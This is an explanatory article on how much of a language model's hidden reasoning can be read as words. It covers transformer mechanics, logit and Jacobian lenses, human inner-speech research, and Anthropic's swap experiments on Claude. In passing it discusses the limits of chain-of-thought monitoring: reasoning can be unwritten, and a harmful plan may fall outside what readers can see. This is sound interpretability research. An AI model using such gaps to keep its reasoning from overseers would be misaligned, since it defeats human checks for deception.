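# How much of a language model's reasoning can be put into words

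## What it means for a computation to be put into words

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. On a hard problem, the model often writes out its working before answering, and researchers call that text the chain of thought. But the model also calculates between one word and the next, using lists of numbers that users never see. Some intermediate steps occur only in these lists, and researchers call this latent reasoning.

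How closely the hidden part resembles language is an open question, and the answer affects how well people can check models for deception or error. Many of them read the chain of thought. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that this practice assumes the model's reasoning is in its output at all. Others use tools that inspect the model's internal numbers and return words, which assumes that the numbers hold something words can capture.

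### From a prompt to the next token

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. If each word in the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" is one token, the model starts with six vectors, one at each token position.

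These vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Many researchers now use the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which covers the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models. Each layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds the update to that vector, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This running vector is called the residual stream, and in large models it can be tens of thousands of numbers long. It does no computation itself, but carries results from one layer to another. Its value at one layer and one position is called an activation.

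Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, follows the Jordan prompt through these stages in a contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At the token "Jordan", attention brings in the fact that the previous token was "Michael". Together, the two names act like a key to a database, and the MLPs add what the model has stored about that person. This includes both basketball and Chicago, because nothing at that position shows which fact the text will need. The model retrieves the relevant fact only after it has processed "plays the sport of".

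After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a fixed table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To score each token, the model multiplies the token's row, entry by entry, with the final vector at the last position and adds up the products. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and here " basketball" gets the highest one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

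A language model generates each token with one run through all its layers, called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so the number of sequential steps possible within a pass is fixed too. Attention lets later positions use activations from earlier positions, but only from earlier layers, so it does not remove this limit. To reason through a longer sequence of steps, a standard model has to generate tokens and take them back in as input. This is the main reason a chain of thought makes models better at hard problems.

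### Four senses of "in words"

Tokens appear only at the start and end of a forward pass, and everything between is arithmetic on vectors. Whether any of that arithmetic is "in words" depends on what the phrase means, and people use it in at least four ways.

Suppose a model must answer "(3 + 4) * 2 =" immediately, without writing out any working, and outputs 14. The natural method is to add 3 and 4 to get 7, then double it. Nanda uses this example to argue that models need some kind of working memory, because 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer, and a model using this method has to hold it in the residual stream from one layer to a later one. Does that intermediate step count as being in words?

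It is not *written*. The text contains 3, 4, 2 and 14.

It may be *reportable*, meaning that the model could state it if asked. A model asked how it got 14 will very likely reply that 3 plus 4 is 7 and twice 7 is 14. But it could draw the same reply from schoolbook explanations in its training data, without access to the earlier calculation. In the same set of commentaries, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's account of its own addition had little to do with how it had reached the result.

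The step may also be *decodable*, meaning that a tool can read it from an activation as a word. The simplest such tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower of the layers it examines, the lens returns filler such as "been" and "not". After layer 26, "legs" and "spider", a word that is not in the prompt, appear, and "eight" appears at layer 29. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, ranks the tokens that an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

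A decoded word may still be a by-product that no later layer uses. Researchers test this by intervening on the activation. In a swap, they replace one concept's vector with another's, such as seven with eight, and see whether the answer changes to 16. Without such a test, decoding shows only that the activation contains the information.

Finally, the step may be *describable*, meaning that a researcher who has worked out the mechanism can explain it in ordinary language, for example by saying that certain components add the bracketed numbers and others double the result. A step can be decodable without being describable, since someone can read "seven" off an activation without knowing how the model computed it. Nanda makes the same distinction between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithm, and counts the J-lens as a tool for finding variables.

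A computation can also be describable without being decodable. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The programmer can describe every step, but an observer without the key can't read anything from the numbers.

Decoding can also fail because a concept's name is more than one token long. Many models split numbers into separate digits, so "22" is two tokens, but Nanda thinks such a model probably still has a single internal direction for twenty-two. A tool that can only return single tokens would miss it, even though the concept has a name. A tool's failure to find a word is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that no word exists.

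### Three positions

One view holds that hidden computation is word-like: the unwritten steps are mostly things the model could have written and did not. The best argument for it concerns what models are for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic study of Claude that introduced the J-lens, notes that a language model can act only by producing tokens. An internal format already aligned with the vocabulary would save later layers some translation. Most of what the model takes in is text as well. (The study offers this as a possible explanation of its results and leaves open whether its account of them is complete.)

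If hidden computation is word-like, the chain of thought will leave out some steps, but they will be of a familiar kind, and asking the model to write more should recover them. A good enough decoder of the model's activations would return nearly all the steps, and swapping a decoded word would change the answer to match.

The opposite view, common in the literature, is that hidden computation is largely wordless. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025) places latent reasoning in a "non-verbal, high-dimensional latent space". *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) starts from the finding that models often reach the right answer before they finish writing out the steps, and attributes this to "internal, non-verbal computation". Quanta Magazine describes the processing as "far from the world of words".

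Describing a model's computation as numbers or vectors identifies the medium, but not what it encodes. A text file on a disk is also a string of numbers. Vectors can encode words or something quite unlike words, and it takes experiments to tell which. If a model reaches its answer before finishing its written steps, that shows it did not need the remaining ones, but not what form its unwritten steps took.

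If the wordless view is right, the chain of thought is at best a translation, and it could leave out or misstate whatever decided the answer, even without any attempt to conceal it. Someone reading the activations would get lists of plausible words, but swapping or deleting those words would not change the answer. Only a researcher who reconstructed the mechanism would find the steps that produced the answer, and describing them might require geometry or equations.

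A third view, between these two, is that hidden computation is word-like to a degree that depends on its job. Nanda argues that many parts of the network may produce the concept "basketball" and many others may use it, so it helps if they all represent it with the same direction, much as programmers agree on a common interface. Outputting a concept's name is a common use of it, so that direction will often be close to the one for the token. But when only one circuit produces a result and only one other circuit uses it, the two can use an encoding that the rest of the network doesn't share.

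Readers would then be able to follow only some of a model's reasoning, but they could learn which kinds. The chain of thought would show reasoning with too many steps to fit into one forward pass, but not reasoning short enough to fit. As Nanda warns, larger and more capable models can do more in a single pass, so the hidden share should grow. Activations would reveal the intermediate conclusions that a model uses flexibly, but not the routine processing underneath. The important question for safety would then be whether a harmful plan falls within the reasoning that can be read.

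### Why "how much" has several answers

It would be convenient to settle the matter with a percentage. But a percentage of what?

One possible measure of how much a component contributes is variance, or how much the activations differ across prompts. Researchers run many prompts through the model, record the activations, and calculate what fraction of the total variance the component accounts for. They can also measure causal effect by changing the component and counting how often the answer changes accordingly. A third measure is the share of tasks affected, which researchers find by removing (ablating) the component and counting the tasks on which the model gets worse.

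An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose an activation has 100 numbers, each of which is +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, so that each contributes equally to the variance. Seven of them vary together. On prompts like the sum above, all seven are +1 if the bracket comes to seven and −1 if it comes to eight. The other 93 vary independently and track unrelated things such as punctuation and position in the sentence. In the unembedding, the row for "14" has 1 at each of the seven places, the row for "16" has −1 at the same places, and both rows have 0 everywhere else.

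For (3 + 4) * 2, the score of "14" is 7 and the score of "16" is −7, so the model answers 14. Reversing the signs of the seven numbers swaps the scores and changes the answer to 16, while reversing the signs of the other 93 changes neither score. The seven numbers have all of the effect on this answer, though they account for only 7% of the variance.

If the same imaginary model does ten kinds of task and only two of them use the seven numbers, deleting those numbers harms 20% of the tasks. The component's share can therefore correctly be given as 7%, 100% or 20%, depending on the measure.

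| Measure | What the researcher does | Share of the seven numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Records activations over many prompts | 7% |
| Causal effect on the sum | Reverses the signs and watches the answer | 100% |
| Tasks affected | Deletes the numbers and retests all ten tasks | 20% |

Real networks show the same gap. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) describes a small network trained to detect two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step used both in the same way. Yet in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one only about 5%. This is partly because networks learn simple features earlier, and a feature learned earlier tends to explain more of the variance. Training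 the complicated feature first narrowed the difference. The paper therefore defines a feature's computational role separately from the variance it explains.

The numbers for Claude happen to be close to those in the invented case. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* splits the vectors for various concepts into a part built from a few J-lens directions, each tied to one token, and a remainder. The token-linked part typically held 6–7% of the variance. The researchers asked Claude to think of an item in some category and name it. They tried to change the item by swapping one part or the other, scaling both changes to the same size. Swapping the token-linked part put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

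The two success rates do not add up to 100%, and should not be expected to, because they come from separate experiments. Both measure success at naming a concept, a task on which a word-like component has an obvious advantage. The balance could be different on another task.

The same study found that the token-linked part of Claude's activations as a whole never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. This doesn't prove that 90% of the model's thinking is wordless because, as *J-Space* points out, a share of variance is not a share of the model's dimensions or an amount of information.

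Counting tasks comes closest to what most people want to know, but the result depends on which tasks are included. The Anthropic study ran its ablations on fourteen tasks. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, built a benchmark of 4,000 items to measure how well models reason internally in different domains. A component that serves multi-step reasoning would look unimportant on a list made up mostly of grammar and sentiment tasks, but indispensable on a list of logic puzzles.

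## Human thinking with and without words

Long before there were language models, philosophers and psychologists disagreed about whether thinking happens in words. Plato had Socrates define thought as the talk that the soul has with itself. In 1929 the behaviourist John B. Watson wrote that thinking was merely talking with concealed muscles, though a few pages later he allowed for thinking without words. Much of the evidence comes from asking people how they think. The rest comes mainly from brain damage and brain scans, which do not depend on people describing their own minds correctly.

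Inner speech is the experience of talking silently to oneself. Language is the wider ability to understand and produce words and sentences. A person who experiences no inner speech at some moment might still be using language without noticing, so evidence about one does not settle questions about the other.

### Sampling thoughts with a beeper

Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, has spent decades collecting descriptions of ordinary moments. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, a participant carries a beeper that sounds at random during a normal day and jots down whatever was in their experience just before each beep. They collect about six moments, and within 24 hours an interviewer goes through each one with them. The process repeats on several more days.

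The repetition trains participants to observe their own experience. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) explain in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* that most people have little practice at this, and that simply asking them about their experience is not enough. Because the beeps are random, participants can't select moments that fit what they already believe about their minds. The interviewer also avoids looking for any particular kind of experience.

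Many moments of thought contain no words. In *Unsymbolized thinking*, Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) describe a woman they call Abigail, who was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his pickup truck. She reported no words and no picture of Julio or either vehicle, yet the thought was definitely about him and those two vehicles. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking, the experience of a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. It is more specific than a hunch and usually comes all at once, rather than one part after another as in a sentence.

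One clue that a thought was not in words is that people keep changing the wording when they describe it. Another participant, Evelyn, was watching a commercial for an internet provider and wondering how much cheaper the provider was than a competitor. In a short part of the interview, she phrased the thought four or five ways, always with the same meaning. People describing inner speech, by contrast, soon become confident about the exact words.

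The best-known figures come from Heavey and Hurlburt (2008). They gave 407 students a questionnaire about psychological symptoms, divided them into ten groups by score, and randomly picked three from each group. These 30 students each contributed about ten moments. Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, compared these results with the answers that 260 other students gave on a questionnaire about their inner lives.

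| Kind of experience | Share of sampled moments (30 people) | Average questionnaire rating (260 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 34% | 66 out of 100 |
| Inner speech | 26% | 68 out of 100 |
| Feelings | 26% | 74 out of 100 |
| Unsymbolized thinking | 22% | 38 out of 100 |
| Attention to a sensation | 22% | 62 out of 100 |

The sampled shares add up to more than 100% because one moment can contain several kinds of experience.

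Individual results varied widely around these averages. Inner speech ranged from 0% to 75% of a person's moments, and five of the 30 people had none. Unsymbolized thinking ranged from 0% to 80%, and eight had none. With only ten moments per person, some of these zeros are probably due to chance. If everyone had the same 26% chance of inner speech at every beep, one or two people in 30 would still report none. For unsymbolized thinking, at 22%, it would be two or three. The actual counts were about three times as high, so people probably differ. But a zero in ten moments does not mean that someone never talks to themselves.

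Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, found that questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as sampling did, and urged caution about the questionnaires. One possible reason for the higher ratings in the 2019 study is how students used the scales, which ran from "never" to "always" or from "none" to "all". A student who marks a point two thirds of the way along may not mean two thirds of all moments.

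Before sampling, "Jane", a participant in *What goes on in the resting-state?*, estimated that she experienced words 90% or 95% of the time. In her everyday samples, words or even hints of words appeared in only 14% of moments, and unsymbolized thinking in 25%.

Other beeper studies have produced very different numbers. In an early one, described in the review *Inner Speech*, students filled in a short questionnaire at each beep and reported an interior monologue in about three quarters of samples. Hurlburt would say that untrained people report what they expect to find. A critic could answer that his interviewers persuade people to discount their inner speech. Hurlburt and Akhter acknowledge that an interviewer could lead participants towards unsymbolized thinking, and they ask for studies by researchers outside their group.

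### Do people observe wordless thoughts or infer them?

Psychologists had a similar argument a century ago. Researchers in Würzburg reported thoughts without images, while Edward Titchener and his colleagues at Cornell insisted that a well-trained observer could always find at least a faint one. They never resolved the dispute, which helped discredit introspection as a scientific method. Hurlburt and Akhter cite a later review of the original reports, which concluded that participants in the two laboratories had mostly described the same experience and that the researchers had disagreed about what it meant.

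The philosopher Peter Carruthers made a different objection in 1996. He accepts that people often have thoughts without words or images, but denies that these thoughts are conscious. He argues that when the beep sounds, people quickly work out what they must have been thinking and mistake this interpretation for an observation. One of Hurlburt's participants, Diane, was looking at a box of cereal in a supermarket. She reported wondering wordlessly whether to buy it, thinking it might go to waste because she didn't normally eat breakfast, and considering the cost. Carruthers points out that an observer who knew her habits and saw her looking at the price label could have guessed all this.

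Hurlburt and Akhter concede that Carruthers could be right, but they reply that the same argument would also undermine reports of inner speech and images. They also ask why someone looking for a plausible answer would choose one they considered impossible. Many new participants assume that all thinking is in words and are uneasy when they can't find any words. When Evelyn's interviewer suggested words and pictures, she still described the experience as just thinking. In the researchers' experience, beginners more often make the opposite mistake of reporting inner speech, and they withdraw those reports as their skill improves.

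The argument from unease is weaker than it first appears. Evelyn might have inferred only *what* she had been wondering, not that the thought was wordless. She would have been just as uncomfortable when the interviewer asked about words and pictures and she found none to report. The comparison with inner speech is not decisive either, because silent words and images have something like a sound or a look that a person can observe. If an unsymbolized thought has no sensory quality, it is unclear what a person could notice.

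Hurlburt (2009), in *Unsymbolized Thinking, Sensory Awareness, and Mindreading*, partly agreed with Carruthers, suggesting that unsymbolized thoughts may have subtle sensory elements as long as these are not the focus of attention. He also reported that trained participants almost never directly observe what philosophers call attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. Beginners sometimes say they do but withdraw the claim when questioned, whereas they stand by their reports of unsymbolized thoughts. This is perhaps his best evidence that unsymbolized thoughts differ from attitudes.

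Wordless thoughts might also be inner speech that a person begins to produce but abandons before experiencing any words, an explanation Vicente and Martínez-Manrique develop in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*. The thought would feel wordless even though the system for producing language had helped to form it.

Carruthers and Hurlburt agree that thoughts occur without inner speech, but disagree about whether people are conscious of them. Neither position shows that these thoughts occur without language. Hurlburt and Akhter say they take no view on the processes behind the experience. Researchers have studied people who lost most of their language to learn whether thinking requires it.

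### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. If a kind of reasoning depends on language, people with severe aphasia should be unable to do it.

Varley, Klessinger and Romanowski (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain, where most people's language areas lie. The men had severe difficulty with grammar, including sentences in which word order shows who did what to whom, and some trouble with number words. Yet their basic arithmetic was intact, and they could handle the order of numbers in subtraction, where 12 − 5 and 5 − 12 have different answers. They could also solve problems with brackets, similar to the (3 + 4) * 2 in the previous section.

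The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out that the men had learned mathematics before their injuries. Language may still be necessary for a child to learn arithmetic, or for humans to have developed it, even if an adult can later calculate without it.

Some people can still understand events after losing most of their language. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with global aphasia, a severe impairment in both producing and understanding language. In a picture-naming test, neither could correctly name any item aloud, and in writing one named 24 of 60 items and the other named two. But when they looked at drawings of one character doing something to another, they judged whether the event was plausible almost as well as healthy people their age. They were much worse at matching sentences to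 pictures.

When healthy volunteers did the plausibility task in a brain scanner, their language areas responded, even to the drawings. People may therefore use their language areas for a task they could do without those areas. The two patients did still have some language, though, since both understood many single words.

Studies of larger groups seem to point the other way. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with more severe aphasia tend to do worse on two reasoning tests. In Raven's Matrices, they choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, they work out a sorting rule from feedback and adapt when it changes. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* also reports a strong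 relationship between language and exact number skills, such as calculation and counting.

These findings need not contradict Varley's, because a large stroke can damage neighbouring brain areas and harm both language and reasoning even if neither depends on the other. If even one person calculates well with almost no grammar, adult calculation cannot require intact grammar. But the correlations are still consistent with the idea that words help. Someone sorting cards might silently repeat "colour" to remember the current rule, and perform worse if they couldn't.

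Researchers also have trouble telling how much inner speech survives in aphasia. In *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, 11 patients looked at pairs of pictures and judged silently whether the names rhymed. They got 54% right, close to chance, compared with 87% when the experimenter said the words. Yet in the pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants reported using inner speech often. One sometimes saw the words in his head, as if on a teleprompter, instead of hearing or saying them. The studies involved different patients, so their results can't be compared directly, but a person could use inner speech often and still be unable to compare sounds with it.

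### The brain's language network

Brain imaging lets researchers study the same question in healthy people. They first locate each volunteer's language network by finding the areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They then give the volunteer other tasks and check whether the same areas respond.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) draws on this research and on studies of aphasia. In healthy adults, the brain's language network responds strongly to language but little, if at all, to tasks such as arithmetic and logic. For example, Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene (2016) asked 15 professional mathematicians to judge spoken statements about advanced mathematics. While thinking about the statements, the mathematicians used brain areas largely separate from those for language.

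Fedorenko and colleagues argue for a double dissociation between language and thought. People can lose language and still reason, and people with serious reasoning problems can have good language skills. They conclude from this, and from properties of language itself, that the main function of language in modern humans is communication.

That conclusion goes further than the claim that some thinking doesn't need language, and it has attracted more opposition. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull argues that language is not "for" anything, and that it creates thoughts instead of expressing existing ones. He bases his argument on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art. Even if he is right about some thoughts, such as a legal argument or a pun, that would not show that the men in Varley's study needed grammar for arithmetic.

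*Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, a comment in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, questions the boundaries of the network. If language is that widely distributed, a task might use it without activating the areas that Fedorenko's group measures. The group has published a reply, but the dispute depends partly on what counts as language. Comparing sentences with made-up words is a good way to find areas that process grammar and meaning. It is less suited to finding areas that handle the sounds of words or the movements of speech, since made-up words have sounds too. Low activity in the language network is therefore better evidence that someone isn't composing sentences than that they aren't imagining the sounds of words.

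### People who report little inner speech

In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024) asked whether reported differences in inner speech have any practical effect. They proposed the word anendophasia for a lack of inner speech. They used a questionnaire to select 46 adults who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot, and gave them four tasks.

The low group remembered fewer words from short lists and had more difficulty judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. In the memory task, the gap disappeared among participants who reported saying the words aloud, which suggests that speaking aloud can make up for a lack of inner speech.

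The groups did not differ reliably on the other two tasks. One required participants to switch between adding and subtracting, which earlier research had linked to silent self-instruction ("now subtract"). The other tested whether categories affect how quickly people compare silhouettes of animals. If people silently name what they see, two different cats should be harder to tell apart than a cat and a dog, and people without inner speech might show less of this effect. The low group may have used another method, or inner speech may contribute little to either task in anyone. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small difference.

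People who reported little inner speech did worse at rhyming, which suggests that the questionnaire picked up a real difference between the groups, even if it gave a poor estimate of how often they talk to themselves. The psychologist Henry Schlinger, whom *Response* quotes, suggests that people who report little self-talk may just not be aware of it, but in that case they should still have been able to compare the sounds of words. The result does not show that having less inner speech caused the poorer rhyming, since people who find it hard to hold sounds in mind may experience less inner speech as a result.

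### When people explain themselves wrongly

Carruthers supported his objection with experiments in which people wrongly explain their own choices. The classic paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The pair on the far right won 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left 12%. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, so they explain it with whatever seems plausible, much as an outsider would.

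Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found that people often don't notice when their choice has been switched, an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches. When they missed a switch, they defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as the ones for real choices.

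In both experiments, people explained *why* they had chosen something. Hurlburt asks what a person was experiencing at a particular moment, and avoids questions about causes. A shopper who is wrong about why they chose the stockings could still be right that they were silently saying "nice and soft" at the time. So Nisbett and Wilson's results show that confident self-interpretation happens, as Carruthers's argument requires, but they don't show that it produced Diane's report.

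How researchers question people also matters. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice blindness experiment, but on some trials an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had made the decision. Participants detected 80% of the switches after the interview and 33% without it. This is encouraging for Hurlburt's method, although people can remember a decision better without knowing what caused it.

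In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed a general account of when to trust people's reports of their own thinking. In their view, people can report information currently in short-term memory, but not the processes that put it there. Someone working out 24 × 36 aloud may say "144" after multiplying 24 by 6, but can't describe how their memory supplied 6 × 4. As a skill becomes automatic, intermediate results may stop entering short-term memory, and then the person can't report those either.

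Ericsson and Simon recommended that people say their thoughts as they occur, without trying to explain them. Saying a thought aloud should change little if it is already in words. People have to translate other thoughts, which takes time and may leave things out. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on people's accuracy, though it tended to slow them down. Asking people for explanations generally improved their performance. These results don't show that the spoken accounts were complete.

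### Language, inner speech and report

"Thinking without words" can mean that a person doesn't need language for a task, that they aren't talking to themselves during it, or that they can't say how they did it. The aphasia cases suggest that adults don't need language for arithmetic or for understanding pictured events, at least if they learned to do both while their language was intact. Experience sampling suggests that people often think without inner speech, even if Carruthers is right that they infer the thoughts they report. The stocking and photograph experiments concern causes that people can't report, and provide little evidence about whether people were thinking in words.

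A person's thinking can be wordless in one way and not in another. Someone with aphasia may have very little grammar left and still describe hearing words in their head. The shoppers could have talked silently to themselves the whole time without knowing that position had influenced them. Abigail had no words in mind when the beeper sounded, but she could tell the interviewer exactly what she had been wondering.

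## Hidden reasoning steps in Claude that can be read as words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They decoded unwritten steps in Claude's reasoning as single words. When they exchanged those words for others inside the activations, Claude often gave the answer that the new word implied. Abigail could tell her interviewer what she had been wondering, but nobody could have made a similar change in her mind, such as replacing Julio's truck with a bicycle, and watched what she thought next.

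The researchers ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated some on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. All three models are from late 2025. The researchers number each model's layers from 0 to 100, so layer 50 is always halfway through.

### From the logit lens to the J-lens

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's unembedding, here called W, to a vector h from an earlier layer, after the rescaling ("norm") that the model normally does first:

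scores = W · norm(h)

This assumes a concept has the same direction at every layer. The assumption is reasonable near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the running vector, but it often fails earlier. That may be why the lens returned only filler words in Gemma's lower layers in the *J-Space* example.

The logit lens can still find hidden steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model trained on facts that take two steps to connect, like going from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. By layer 5, the lens gave a high probability to the unstated middle item.

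To read earlier layers, Gurnee and colleagues asked which tokens the model would become more likely to produce if an activation changed slightly. The standard tool for this is a Jacobian, a table of slopes that show how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the formula x² + 3y, for example, raising x by 0.01 near x = 1 raises the result by about 0.02, so the slope for x is 2. The slope for y is 3. Near x = 5, the slope for x is 10. A language model's Jacobian has a slope for each pair of numbers, one from the earlier vector and one from the final vector. These slopes also depend on the starting point, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

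The researchers therefore averaged them. They ran 1,000 prompts, resembling the text that models learn from, and measured how the vector h at each position t affects the final vector z at that position and every later position t′. For each layer, this gives one matrix:

J = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂h(t), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this matrix before the usual last steps:

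scores = W · norm(J · h)

Each row of W · J is a J-lens vector, the direction in activation space that corresponds to one token. If J were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

Averaging separates what a model could say from what it is about to say. Suppose a direction in the activations stands for spiders. This invented table shows how much strengthening that direction would raise three words' scores later in each of four texts.

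| Text | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about legs | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A list of animals | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A description of a trap | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A children's story | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

"Spider" has the highest average across all four texts, because the model might use that word wherever the concept occurs. Someone who looked only at the question about legs would label the direction "eight" instead.

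Including later positions also matters. In the Michael Jordan example, "basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but likely to appear later in the text. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position only slightly outperformed the logit lens in Anthropic's comparisons, though the Anthropic team found those versions easier to interpret in earlier layers.

An older alternative, the tuned lens, learns from examples to predict the model's final output from an earlier vector. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, it tended to skip ahead to the answer. Nanda explains that a model thinking about one thing usually goes on to think about related things, so a tool trained to predict the final output will include those too. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off this further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation holds now.

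### What the average keeps

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, illustrate this with four open models and work out which directions survive the averaging. They express the strength of a direction in the averaged matrix as a product:

strength = size of effect × agreement across positions × agreement across texts

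The size is the direction's average effect on the final vectors. Each agreement is a fraction between 0 and 1 that shows how much of the effect remains after averaging. A direction with an effect of 10, agreement of 0.9 across positions and agreement of 0.1 across texts has a strength of 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9. A direction with an effect of 2 and agreement of 0.9 on both has a strength of 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62. The J-lens therefore favours a steady signal, such as the topic of a document, over one with a larger effect that depends on context.

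For example, *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) applied the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B. At the token for a country's name, the lens ranked that name first or second among all words from layer 1 onwards. At layer 4, it ranked the ordinary words from the paper's antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own tokens. Words with more dictionary senses generally ranked lower ("flat" has 24 senses, "decorative" has one). *MicroLens* attributes this to ambiguous words having no consistent effect until the context settles their meaning, so their effects largely cancel out in the average.

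Zahedi and colleagues also compared each word's J-lens direction with its row in the unembedding, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity averaged 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33 of 34. In the middle of the model, a word's J-lens vector therefore differs greatly from its unembedding row, though later layers usually turn it into that word. This qualifies any claim that hidden reasoning is "in words", because the J-lens finds concepts that have one-token names, and a name may not capture everything the vector represents.

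Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, not a separate compartment of the model. To find an activation's J-space component, a program selects the vectors, usually no more than 25, that best rebuild the activation when added together in positive amounts. Whatever they don't reproduce is the remainder. The limit on the number of vectors is essential because a model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in each vector, so an unlimited combination of J-lens vectors might reproduce any activation.

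### Exchanging a spider for an ant

The Anthropic team gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens ranked "spider" highly, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether Claude was using "spider", the team swapped it for "ant".

In a simplified example, the activation is (5, 1, 3), the J-lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), and the one for "ant" is (0, 1, 0). The activation contains five units of spider and one of ant. Swapping these amounts gives (1, 5, 3) and leaves the third number, which is unrelated to either animal, unchanged. The researchers made this kind of swap at every token position across a range of layers and let the model complete its forward pass.

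Real J-lens vectors overlap, so measuring the activation along each one separately would count the shared part twice. The researchers put the two vectors side by side in a matrix V and solve for the pair of amounts c that best accounts for the activation h. With c′ as the same pair in reverse order, the new activation is:

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

After the swap, Claude's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6, even though the prompt still described an animal that spins webs. If "spider" had been a by-product that later layers didn't use, the answer would have stayed at 8.

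### Sums, rhymes and opposites

Some problems have more than one hidden step. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and the natural way to solve this gives 21 and then 42 as intermediate results. None of the three numbers appeared in the J-lens in the first third of the layers. They then rose in the rankings together until around layer 71, where their ranks diverged. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

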